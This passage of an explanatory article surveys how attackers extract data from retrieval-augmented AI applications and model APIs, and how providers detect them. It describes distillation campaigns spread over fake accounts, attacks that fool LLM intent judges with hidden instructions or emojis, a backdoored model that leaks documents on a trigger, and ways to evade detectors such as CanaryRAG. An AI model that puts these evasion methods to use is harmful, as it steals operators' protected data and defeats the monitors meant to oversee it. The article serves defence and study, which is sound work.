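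The tests included no rate limits, but they included a content filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, which checked each full prompt and each answer. SNAPRAG still recovered 50.7% to 96.3% of the stores. The filter screens for categories of harm such as hate speech and unqualified medical advice, so its decisions seemed to depend largely on the subject of the passages. With a store of Wikipedia articles, it blocked 816 of 2,000 queries, which an operator counting blocked requests per account would have noticed immediately. It blocked 12 of 1,000 queries when the store held scientific papers.

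Cost hardly limits such attacks. The text that SNAPRAG sent and received to extract half a store would have cost between 33 and 60 cents at October 2026 rates for GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model.

### Campaigns spread over thousands of accounts

An attacker who can't reduce the number of queries can split them across accounts. If an attack needs *V* requests within *D* days and each account may send *c* per day, it takes *V*/(*cD*) accounts. Extracting half of the 10,000-passage store in one day takes 14 accounts under a cap of 100 requests each. The distillation campaigns of 2026 split their queries in the same way on a much larger scale.

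In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers to train their models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account, but usage varied widely. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, and said they came from "hundreds" of accounts, which therefore averaged at least 3,400 each. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic gave no dates for the campaigns, so these totals can't be converted into daily rates.

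A later accusation does allow that calculation. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators in June. According to the letter, operators affiliated with Alibaba generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day over 45 days.

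Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described campaigns that it attributed to seven Chinese companies. For some campaigns, it gave enough detail to calculate an average rate, and these rates differ enormously.

| Anthropic's attribution | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
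| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 850 |

The Zhipu figure is correct only if the 273 accounts carried all the exchanges counted in those ten days. A cap of 100 exchanges per account per day would have constrained the last two campaigns in the table until the operators added accounts. The average account in the other three campaigns would never have reached the cap.

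Lowering the cap doesn't solve the problem. At 20 requests a day, the campaign in the June letter would have needed 32,000 accounts, about 7,000 more than it had. But honest customers would have hit the limit constantly. An agent that makes 20 tool calls to answer one question sends at least 20 requests to the model, so a single question could use up the day's allowance. Banning accounts one at a time has a similar weakness. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had traced to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

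Request volume may reveal preparations for an attack even when the attack itself is well hidden. In one case, a company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different technique for obtaining Claude's protected reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the company then built a larger campaign on the few techniques that had worked. Counting rejected requests can expose this kind of testing if the operator can tell that the requests come from one source.

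Some data collection adds no requests that a provider could count as suspicious. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that ordinary people used to access the model. According to the same report, Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In both cases, the requests were genuine questions from real users.

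### How providers link accounts

To detect a divided campaign, a provider has to put the accounts back together. The two Anthropic reports mention several kinds of clue:

- Accounts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods. They also sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, as if software were spreading a workload among them.
- Network addresses and other infrastructure connected accounts that had no visible relationship. This is harder when the operators route traffic through home internet connections, as Alibaba's allegedly did.
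- Request metadata, the technical details that accompany a message, led to named people. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.
- Prompts shared a structure. In one pattern, variations of a harmless-looking request for data analysis arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. In the campaign attributed to Alibaba, every request carried the same fixed instruction to write out the model's reasoning.
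- Other companies had observed the same actors on their own platforms, which in some cases confirmed the link.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it combines these clues. A simple method would link any two accounts that share a clue, group accounts that are linked directly or through other accounts, and apply the limit to each group's total. Suppose 14 accounts each send the support assistant 99 requests a day, just below the cap of 100. If they all share a few payment cards and one prompt template, the provider can group them and count 1,386 requests, which is enough to collect half the store in a day.

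This method can also link the accounts of unrelated people. Thousands of students may share a university's network address, and if one of them shares a payment card with a reseller, all of their accounts join the reseller's cluster. A provider can reduce this risk by giving more weight to rare shared details, such as one card used on 50 accounts, and by requiring at least two shared details before linking two accounts.

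Commercial resellers create a more serious version of the same problem. Anthropic described a proxy network, which is a service that passes on other people's requests. The network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. In September, Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Accounts in the same network may therefore serve different customers, so identifying the company behind a request takes further evidence.

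### Who was behind the campaigns

That further evidence is mostly private. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence, but outsiders can't check the payment records or metadata it relies on.

OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September. Its report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describes an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, with the earliest activity in the first week of July. The operators manipulated interactions with the models so that the models reproduced the protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company linked a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link.

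The US government made broader accusations in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say that the companies spread their requests over several providers and automatically switch routes when a provider blocks them.

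The advisory supports Anthropic's general account, but it may not be independent confirmation, since Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

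Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. It had also not replied to *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, by the time Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* the next day. The article quotes Tian Feng, who attributed the accusations to anxiety about American technological dominance and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Tian formerly headed the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique, but it objects that these companies used false identities and had no permission. Tian's point about common practice doesn't answer that objection.

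Detecting an attack depends more on whether accounts act together than on who is behind them. A provider can block a cluster of accounts without knowing who pays for them. Knowing who is responsible helps later, for example in recognising the same organisation when it returns with new accounts.

### What an application builder can copy

A company that builds a support assistant on someone else's model is in a much weaker position than Anthropic to detect extraction. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sorts the evidence into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who makes the request, where it comes from on the network, and how the requester behaves over time. A model developer has nearly all of this for traffic on its own API, but may have little or none for customers who reach the same model through a cloud provider. Amazon, for example, promises its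 cloud customers that it won't share their inputs or the model's outputs with model developers. If an attacker divides a campaign among several hosts, each host sees only part of it.

The builder sees only its own users' traffic, but it can collect all four kinds of evidence there. It has to do this itself, because the model provider may receive all of the assistant's requests under a single API key. To the provider, a sweep by one user may look like a small rise in the application's total traffic.

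Several of the large providers' methods work at this scale. The builder can count each account's requests and tokens per day as well as per minute, and combine the totals for accounts that share a payment card or an address. It can also remove the variable part of each message, such as the product name, and look for the same template across accounts. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions with far more usage than their price suggests. Both checks need only the builder's own billing records and request logs.

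A small company can't use some other methods. It won't receive reports from partners who have recognised the same attacker elsewhere. If its assistant is free and requires no login, it has no payment details or verified identities, so it must rely on addresses and behaviour. It also has less traffic from which to learn what is normal. Anthropic can notice the same prompt arriving from hundreds of accounts, but a sweep of a small knowledge base may involve only 14.

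The builder controls the knowledge base, so it can count how many different passages are retrieved across all users. Suppose customers normally bring up about 1,000 of the 10,000 passages in a fortnight. A sweep that collects half the store in a day brings up 5,000, whether the requests come from one account or 500. The builder can spot that jump without linking the accounts, although it does need to link them to stop the sweep. A new product or a reorganised help site could produce a similar jump, so someone would have to check the cause. An attacker could still evade this count by spreading the same sweep over 200 days. That would add only about 25 new passages a day, which normal variation could easily hide.

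## Can a language model judge whether a request is meant to extract data?

An intent judge, which may be a prompted language model or a small trained classifier, examines the message itself, so it can detect a single-message attack that counting requests would miss. It works well when the wording makes the attacker's aim plain, but poorly when the attacker asks what an ordinary customer would ask.

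### From a message to a decision

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, describe any judging model as a function:

R = P(X, C)

P is the model, X is the text it judges, C is the context the operator supplies, and R is the result. For an intent judge, X is usually one new message. C can include a policy, a few labelled examples and the earlier conversation. R may be a label, a score or a written explanation.

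One way to build an intent judge is to prompt a general-purpose model. The support assistant's software would do the following:

1. It inserts the customer's message into a longer prompt that sets out the policy, for example that customers may ask about refunds but may not copy internal documents.
2. The model writes a verdict, often a single word.
3. The software reads the verdict and either passes the message to the assistant or sends a refusal.

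The other way is to train a small classifier on messages that people have labelled as attacks or legitimate. For each new message, the classifier returns a score rather than text. The score is usually between 0 and 1, and the software blocks the message if the score is above a threshold. The classifier learns what counts as an attack from the labels, not from a written policy.

If the score *p* is the true probability of an attack, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *m* be the cost of missing an attack and *b* the cost of blocking a legitimate message. Blocking is the better choice when *pm* > (1 − *p*)*b*, which means

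p > b / (b + m)

If a leak is 19 times as costly as turning away a customer, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

Raw scores are rarely true probabilities, because attacks are much more common in training data than in real traffic. Suppose half of a classifier's training messages were attacks, and it gives a new message a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one message in 100 is an attack in real traffic, the corrected odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, and the probability is about 8%. An operator can avoid this calculation by testing several thresholds on its own traffic.

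A one-word verdict has no threshold to adjust. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) points out that each wording of the judge's prompt therefore gives one fixed balance between attacks caught and false alarms. The operator can compute a score only with access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible verdict.

Small classifiers are far faster than prompted judges and need far less computation. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, has 86 million parameters, according to *PIDS-Bench* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B, the general model that Fomin prompted as a judge, has 8 billion, about 90 times as many. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and the prompted judge also has to process the policy along with every message. But the prompted judge is much more flexible. If the company decides that customers may now see its repair manuals, someone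 can edit one sentence of the policy, whereas the classifier might need new examples and more training.

Keyword filters need even less computation, but Maiorano's tests showed that paraphrases easily get past them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes tests of a pattern-based detector on three outside collections of attacks, and estimates that pattern matching can catch at most 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections.

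### Six attacks and four defences

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared an intent judge with three other defences. The four knowledge bases it used contained medical conversations, emails from the energy company Enron, text from Harry Potter, and encyclopedia entries about Pokémon.

Five of their six attacks pair a retrieval trigger with an extraction instruction, as SECRET does. The instruction, a command to repeat the retrieved text, is the same in all five, and only the trigger differs:

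- RandText uses random but grammatical sentences written by a language model.
- RandToken strings together random tokens.
- RandEmb picks a random point among the embeddings of general text, then adjusts the query until its own embedding is close to that point.
- DGEA works like RandEmb, but chooses points far from the documents it has already extracted.
- CopyBreak alternates between exploring new topics and guessing the text that comes just before or after an extracted passage.

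The sixth attack, IKEA (Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack), uses ordinary questions rather than commands, on subjects the knowledge base is likely to cover.

The intent judge was a prompted language model that checked each query before retrieval and rejected those it classified as malicious. The similarity threshold discarded any retrieved passage whose embedding was too far from the query's. A third defence added instructions to the system prompt not to reveal sensitive or raw data. The summarising defence told the model to answer with a short summary of the relevant information, or to reply that there was none.

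Qi and colleagues measured extraction at several stages:

- Retrieval effectiveness is the number of different target passages retrieved, divided by the total number retrieved, including repeats. If 200 queries return three passages each and 300 of the 600 are different, the score is 50%. This measures how little the attack repeats itself, and it can be high even if most of the store remains untouched.
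- Generation effectiveness is the similarity between the answers and the retrieved passages. One version compares wording and another compares meaning.
- Combined effectiveness counts the different passages that the answers reproduce closely enough, and divides by the total number retrieved.
- The success rate is the share of queries that retrieve at least one target passage and receive an informative answer.

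The table gives success rates, averaged over the four knowledge bases.

| Attack | No defence | Similarity threshold | System prompt instruction | Summarising | Intent judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RandText | 100% | 73% | 87% | 69% | 0% |
| RandToken | 100% | 57% | 76% | 58% | 0% |
| RandEmb | 100% | 53% | 75% | 53% | 0% |
| DGEA | 100% | 30% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| CopyBreak | 100% | 85% | 78% | 55% | 0% |
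| IKEA | 100% | 99% | 99% | 59% | 98% |

The judge blocked every query from five attacks and almost none from the sixth. All five blocked attacks contain the same command, and the judge's prompt included an example of a malicious request very similar to it. The result shows that a judge can recognise an explicit request to copy retrieved text, whatever random material surrounds it, but not that it can recognise five kinds of attack.

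Among the other defences, the threshold worked best against queries that don't resemble natural questions. On the medical data, queries from RandEmb and DGEA typically had a similarity of about 0.2 to the passages they retrieved, compared with about 0.4 for CopyBreak and IKEA. A cut-off of 0.3 therefore removed many of the artificial queries' results with only modest harm to legitimate users. Raising it to 0.5 stopped nearly all retrieval by the attacks, but also discarded much of the material needed to answer legitimate questions. The threshold's effect also depended heavily on the data. DGEA succeeded with 0.5% of its queries on the Pokémon entries and 80.5% on the Enron emails.

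The system prompt instruction reduced DGEA's combined effectiveness from 60% to 41%. Part of it told the model not to state facts found only in the database. A support assistant that obeyed this would be of little use, because it could not tell customers the refund policy, which is found only in the database.

Summarising reduced the same figure to 26%, and it was the only defence that seriously hindered IKEA, whose success rate on the medical data fell from 100% to 43.5%. Qi and colleagues attribute this to queries that are only weakly related to the retrieved passages, which produce an empty summary. This could also leave an honest customer without an answer when retrieval returns the wrong page. Summarising did little to protect very short documents. DGEA's answers still matched the wording of the Pokémon entries with a score of 87%, because a one-sentence entry is hard to shorten.

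The models that wrote the answers all date from 2024, so the exact percentages may not apply to current applications. The judge's failure to detect IKEA's questions is more likely to persist, because it comes from what those questions contain.

### Why ordinary questions get through

IKEA starts with a varied list of topics suited to the application, such as illnesses for a medical assistant. It picks a topic, asks a natural question about it and checks the answer. A useful answer makes it more likely to choose that topic and related ones again, while a refusal or an irrelevant answer makes it less likely to. According to Gao and colleagues, it also uses names and key phrases from earlier questions and answers as starting points for new questions. The attacker's aim is apparent only from how the questions are chosen, which happens outside the application.

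In the prompt for their judge, Qi and colleagues warned that attackers might ask implicitly for detailed information and told the model to detect such queries. IKEA still succeeded with 93% of its queries on the Enron emails and 100% on the other three knowledge bases. A stricter judge could have blocked more of them, but it would also have blocked patients' questions about their symptoms.

These success rates overstate the damage, though. A query counts as successful if the application retrieves a target passage and gives an informative answer, which also happens when an honest customer asks a good question. The rates measure how often the judge let a question through and the application answered it, not how much private information the attacker gained.

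The other measures suggest that the attacker gained less from each answer. With the judge in place, IKEA's answers averaged 11% for similarity in wording to the retrieved passages and 54% for similarity in meaning. DGEA's answers scored 98% for wording with no defence. IKEA's combined effectiveness was 8%, compared with DGEA's 60%. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes the same trade-off: similarity checks easily detect exact copying, while paraphrasing is stealthier but may lose or change important details.

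How much paraphrasing protects the operator depends on the data. A paraphrased access code is useless to an attacker, and a paraphrased contract may omit the clause that matters. But if the data is a rule that staff refund any order under £20 without asking for proof, a paraphrase reveals almost as much as the original.

### A request that could be innocent

Suppose the company's staff and customers use the same support assistant, and someone writes, "List every refund rule you know." Under the policy that Qi and colleagues gave their judge, this could be an attempt to extract the database, which the judge should block, or a standard question, which it should allow. The judge can't tell which from the text alone, because a new employee might want to learn the rules, a customer might want to know what to expect, and a fraudster might want to find exceptions to exploit.

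Suppose 1,000 people send this message in a year. Of these, 900 work in the refunds department, 80 are honest customers and 20 are fraudsters with customer accounts. If the judge receives only the text, the probability of an attack is 20/1,000, or 2%. That is below the 5% threshold calculated earlier, so the best decision is to allow the request every time, and all 20 fraudsters get the list.

If the software also gives the judge each sender's role, the judge should allow requests from the 900 employees, because none of them is an attacker. Each of the 100 customers has a 20% probability of being an attacker, so the judge should block them all. This stops the fraudsters but also turns away 80 honest people. The role doesn't help the judge separate honest customers from fraudsters, because both groups send the same words from the same kind of account.

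The user's role has to come from the login system. A statement in the message such as "I work in refunds" isn't evidence, since a fraudster can write it too. Even a verified role doesn't show who is sending the request if someone has stolen an employee's account.

The company can avoid most of this guessing by marking each rule as public or staff-only and letting the application retrieve only what the sender may read. This check relies on permissions the company has recorded, so it doesn't require inferring anyone's intentions. All 100 customers then get the public rules, and the fraudsters learn only what they were entitled to know.

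In indirect prompt injection, the user's message contains no evidence of the attack. *RAGLeak* demonstrates another case, in which the attacker tampers with the model before the operator installs it. The model behaves normally until a query contains a trigger the attacker chose, and then it writes out the retrieved documents in encoded form. A reader can't infer the attacker's aim from the query, because the trigger's effect depends entirely on the tampering.

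The opposite mistake is to infer intent from suspicious vocabulary. A programmer may ask how to write a system prompt, or a teacher may ask what prompt injection is. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes NotInject, a test set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. A detector that flags many of these prompts has probably learned to react to the words.

### Tests by people other than the makers

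The makers of several released classifiers report near-perfect accuracy on their own test sets, according to *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026). Outsiders have obtained much worse results. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, tested several detectors on about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public collections. Fomin isn't entirely neutral, because the study also proposes a rival method. That method is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, so the operator needs access to the model's internals.

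| Detector | Extraction attempts caught | Indirect injections caught | Jailbreaks caught | Legitimate prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 100.0% | 37.3% | 48.5% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 15.2% | 27.4% | 28.9% | 3.0% |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8% | 7.1% | 60.0% | 4.4% |
| Fomin's probe | 79.2% | 66.7% | 71.2% | 6.8% |

Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on extraction is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the test material. Two of the collections record attempts to obtain a protected password and use identical system prompts, and such regularities can make a collection easy to recognise. Llama Guard's low score is less surprising, because a request for hidden instructions needn't contain any of the harmful content it screens for.

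Fomin's prompted judge, Llama-3.1-8B, caught only 31.8% of extraction attempts, while the judge in Qi and colleagues' benchmark stopped every explicit command. The difference may come from the judges' instructions. Qi and colleagues wrote theirs specifically for theft from a knowledge base and included an example, while Fomin's covered several kinds of attack and had no examples. Llama-3.1-8B is also a small model from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what a leading model could now achieve.

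Fomin also tested two classifiers built to detect prompt injection. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of legitimate prompts but caught just 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught 99.8% of malicious prompts but also flagged 82.4% of legitimate ones, so a support assistant that used it to block prompts would refuse most of its customers. *MUZZLE* (2026) tested injections placed in web applications and found that classifiers from ProtectAI and Meta performed poorly, as did the DataSentinel detector.

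The wording of a judge's instructions can change its behaviour as much as the choice of model. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four prompts for the same task, and the share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt that reached 93% asked the model to act as a security analyst. With that prompt, the model also flagged 18.9% of legitimate prompts, including 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection. The best prompt that Fomin considered usable caught 46.0% of injections, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. A detection rate measured with only one prompt may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model.

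### Attacks on the judge

An intent judge reads text written by the attacker, who can include instructions meant for the judge. For example, a message might contain a false note that a moderator has already approved it. A prompted judge is vulnerable because it receives the operator's policy and the attacker's message in one text. A small classifier only produces a score, so it can't follow such a note, but unusual spellings or symbols can still distort the score.

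Most of the evidence on manipulating judges comes from those that grade answer quality, so success rates may differ for intent judges. In one experiment reported by Al Masoud and colleagues, up to 73.8% of attempts to manipulate a judge succeeded. Success averaged 50% to 68% against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were leading models in early 2024. In other experiments, a four-word phrase made several judges give any text the highest score. Judges that compared two texts were harder to fool in this way, but an intent judge normally scores one message alone.

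Attackers can also disrupt how a model splits text into tokens. Inserting emojis into harmful text reduced detection by an average of 12% across ten judges. One judge, ShieldLM, caught 71.9% of one jailbreak's unsafe answers without the emojis and 3.5% with them.

The survey describes several remedies, and their measured effects vary widely:

| Attack on the judge | Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
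| Instructions hidden in the judged text | A committee of seven different models | Success fell to between 10% and 19% |
| Instructions hidden in the judged text | Any single defence tested in the same study | Attackers evaded it 32% to 67% of the time |
| Short phrases that raise every score | Flagging text that a language model finds improbable | F1 score of 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Sequences optimised by computer to control the verdict | Three detection methods, two of which look for improbable text | Missed 40% to 100% of attacks |
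| Stock phrases that a judge accepts as correct answers | Training the judge on such phrases, labelled as incorrect | Wrong acceptances fell from as much as 90% to almost none |
| Fifteen different attacks | Changing how the text is split into tokens | Among the best of seven defences, but less accurate on ordinary text |
| Fifteen different attacks | A separate language model that looks for attacks | Among the best of seven defences, but expensive to run |

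The F1 score in the third row combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Checks for improbable text did worse against the optimised sequences partly because the attackers had also optimised them to look natural. Retraining was the most successful remedy, but it targeted one known weakness. The researchers who tested it also found that an automated search of a large collection of sentences could find new phrases with the same effect, so blocking a fixed list of phrases wouldn't have been enough.

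The operator's policy is another weak point. In the study of fifteen attacks, changing the judge's prompt template shifted its resistance to manipulation by up to 40 percentage points. In another study, an attacker who could edit the judging criteria could reduce a judge's accuracy on questions of harm by up to 27.9%, while the judge still did well on the usual validation tests. Independent evaluators rated the altered criteria as better written than the originals. A company should therefore retest its intent judge after every policy change, using examples from its own application.

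Classifiers have a similar weakness in their training data. Attackers who controlled 1% of the data used to train a judge could triple the scores it gave their own texts. A company that downloads a ready-made classifier usually can't inspect all the examples it was trained on.

A judge may also share weaknesses with the assistant it protects. If both use the same model, wording that gets past one may get past the other. Using a different model only partly reduces this risk. Sequences optimised against Llama-3-8B, a small open model, also controlled the verdicts of GPT-4 in 79% of cases and Claude 3 Sonnet in 88%. Al Masoud and colleagues mention that models tend to favour their own output and that evaluators can leave a model out of the group that judges its answers, but they cite no figure for how much leaving it out helps.

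The committee results seem to conflict with Yang's finding that judges from different companies had no clear advantage, but the two tests differed. The committee faced text designed to manipulate particular models, which is less likely to work on all seven at once, whereas nobody had adapted Yang's actions to fool a judge. A varied committee should therefore help more against manipulation than against an ordinary-looking question from IKEA, where every member lacks the same evidence.

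## How can a leak be found when each request looks harmless?

An attacker can make every message look harmless but still has to send related messages and collect the answers. An operator can therefore compare the requests in a session with one another, or compare the answers with the data they might reveal.

### Links between requests

AdvGuard, the detector from Nayan and colleagues, looks for attempts to extract a system prompt, using only the user's requests. If someone asks the support assistant about its guidelines, that is unremarkable, and so is a follow-up asking for the precise wording. Thirty variations on these two requests are harder to explain. AdvGuard looks for such groups in three stages:

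1. A small classifier scores each request, and AdvGuard blocks any that scores above 0.8. This catches openly worded attacks.
2. AdvGuard converts each remaining request into an embedding and links it to the most similar earlier request, provided the two are similar enough. Linked requests form a cluster, and the cluster's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. Once a cluster contains 30 requests, a statistical test checks whether its score is an outlier.
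3. Another classifier examines how the links in an outlying cluster are arranged. If it labels the cluster an attack, AdvGuard refuses all further requests in the session.

The outlier check is Grubbs' test, which measures how far the highest score lies from the rest:

G = (highest cluster score − mean score) / standard deviation

An honest user who revises the same letter many times also produces a large cluster, so a high score alone doesn't prove an attack. The score is a sum of similarities, which doesn't show the cluster's shape. Five requests might form a chain, in which each one revises the last, or a star, in which four vary one original. If the links are equally strong, both shapes have the same score. The final classifier can distinguish the two because it receives the strength of each link and a record of which links share a request. Neither shape is suspicious in itself, but the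 classifier has learned from labelled examples which arrangements are typical of attacks.

Nayan and colleagues mixed four families of attack into five collections of ordinary requests: maths problems, film-review sentences, reading-comprehension questions, general instructions and harmless chatbot prompts. They describe the mix as one attack for every nine ordinary requests. The table shows detection rates averaged over the five collections and includes, for comparison, two classifiers that judge each message separately.

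| Attack family | Prompt Guard 2 | LLM Guard | AdvGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhang and colleagues (paraphrased requests) | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| PromptFuzz (mutated versions of known attacks) | 93% | 94% | 97% |
| PLeak (wording optimised by computer) | 57% | 78% | 97% |
| LeakAgent (a model trained to attack) | 35% | 72% | 97% |
| Highest false-positive rate in any test | 12.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% |

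AdvGuard's advantage is largest where software has optimised the wording of the attack. But the ordinary requests in this test suit its method, because one maths problem has little to do with the next, whereas a real customer tends to stay on one subject. The researchers therefore repeated the test with three collections of real or simulated conversations. AdvGuard caught every attack, with false-positive rates of 1.3% to 3.4%, while the other two detectors caught 85% to 90%. AdvGuard's first stage alone caught only 69%, so comparing requests with one another improved detection.

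The conversations in this test averaged between 4 and 12 turns, far short of the 30 related requests that the later stages need, so the test provides little evidence about programmers who spend 100 messages on a single fault. In a further test that mixed all four attack families into one of the conversation collections, AdvGuard caught 98% of attacks and flagged 3.4% of ordinary requests. At those rates, about a quarter of its alarms would be false if one request in ten were an attack, and more than three-quarters would be false if one in 100 were.

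AdvGuard also worked against attacks that adapted to its refusals. PLeak and LeakAgent recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence, depending on the model, and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. The four target models were small open ones, including GPT-2 from 2019, but AdvGuard never examines the target model, so this limitation matters less than it would for a defence that relied on the model's own refusals.

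The wait for 30 related requests is a more serious weakness. When the researchers reduced the minimum to ten, detection fell to 62%. AdvGuard also clears its record periodically, for example every 24 hours, so an attacker who sends 29 related requests a day, or switches accounts before the thirtieth, would face only the first-stage classifier. Nayan and colleagues suggest that their method could detect other kinds of data theft, but they did not test it on knowledge bases, where an attacker keeps changing the subject and may leave few links between requests.

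### Comparing answers with the protected text

An output check can find a leak no matter how the attacker words the request. A simple version, used as a baseline in *PSM* (2025), suppresses any answer that contains five consecutive words of the system prompt. An answer that changes one word in every five gets past it.

Fuzzy matching tolerates small changes. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that series has *L* words, and the protected text and the answer have *T* and *R* words, the score is

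2L / (T + R)

Suppose the system prompt contains the rule "Refund any order under £20 without asking for proof". The answer "Refund every order below £20 without asking for any proof" has seven words in common with the rule, in the same order, and scores 14/19, or 0.74. The answer "Customers needn't show evidence when claiming back less than £20" shares only "£20" and scores 0.11, although a fraudster learns the same thing from it.

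*Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect on a longer text. A skill is a file of instructions that gives an agent a specialised ability, and its author may want to keep it secret. The researchers asked agents running on five commercial models, including GPT-5, to paraphrase a whole skill or translate it into Chinese. They tried 12 versions of each attack and compared the answers with the original in four ways. In the fourth, another language model, GPT-5.4, estimated how much of the content had leaked.

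| Measure | Rewritten | Translated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Versions that produced no exact copy | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| ROUGE-L | 58–79% | 17–23% |
| Similarity of embeddings | 90–96% | 28–39% |
| Leakage estimated by GPT-5.4 | 85–95% | 91–96% |

Embeddings still matched the rewritten text, but only the language model's estimate detected the translation. The researchers also built a filter that combines this estimate with word overlap. It removed all exact copies in the original attacks and flagged none of the answers to 120 harmless requests. But its reported results against rewriting and translation are contradictory. The filter should remove any answer with estimated leakage above 60%, yet the paper reports that answers averaging about 95% passed.

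Even a perfect measure of meaning would not be enough to detect leaks from a knowledge base. As Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, a good answer has much the same meaning as the passages behind it. They therefore look for something that a good answer should never contain.

### Canaries in retrieved passages

Programmers have used canaries against a similar problem since the 1990s. A running program keeps temporary data in an area of memory called the stack, close to the address that tells it where to continue when a function ends. If an attacker sends more data than the program has reserved space for, the excess can overwrite that address and redirect the program. A stack canary is a value placed between the data and the address. The program uses this value only as a check, so if it has changed when the function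 ends, something has overwritten the stack, and the program stops.

CanaryRAG, the detector from Xie and colleagues, adds random strings to the passages that a RAG application retrieves, usually at the start of each sentence. It adds them while the application assembles the model's input, so the stored documents stay unchanged. The strings are unrelated to the user's question, so a normal answer should not contain them, but a model that copies the passages will usually copy the strings too.

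The attacker may respond by telling the model to leave out strange strings or to write its answer backwards. CanaryRAG therefore processes each request twice, in parallel:

- The target path produces the answer for the user. CanaryRAG holds back each short stretch of text until it has checked it for canaries, and stops the answer if it finds one.
- The oracle path gives a smaller model one of the retrieved passages, the user's request, and an instruction to copy the passage. This copy should contain the canaries. If the user's request includes an instruction to remove or disguise text, that instruction tends to spoil the copy as well, and the missing canaries set off an alarm.

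The table shows how the two paths work together. The last row is an inference from the design, not a test result.

| Request | Canaries in the answer | Canaries in the oracle's copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | No | Yes | Passes |
| Instruction to copy the passages | Yes | Yes | Alarm |
| Instruction to copy them in disguise | No | No | Alarm |
| Ordinary question from an attacker | No | Yes | Passes |

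CanaryRAG detected 99.2% of standard extraction attacks on a medical assistant. The researchers then designed attacks for someone who knows about the canaries. The prompts told the model to answer briefly before extracting the data, so that the oracle would begin by copying as expected. When the prompts also told the model to omit the canaries, CanaryRAG detected 94.1% of the attacks, compared with 51.8% without the oracle path. It detected 95.6% of attacks that disguised the output, compared with 23.4% without the oracle path.

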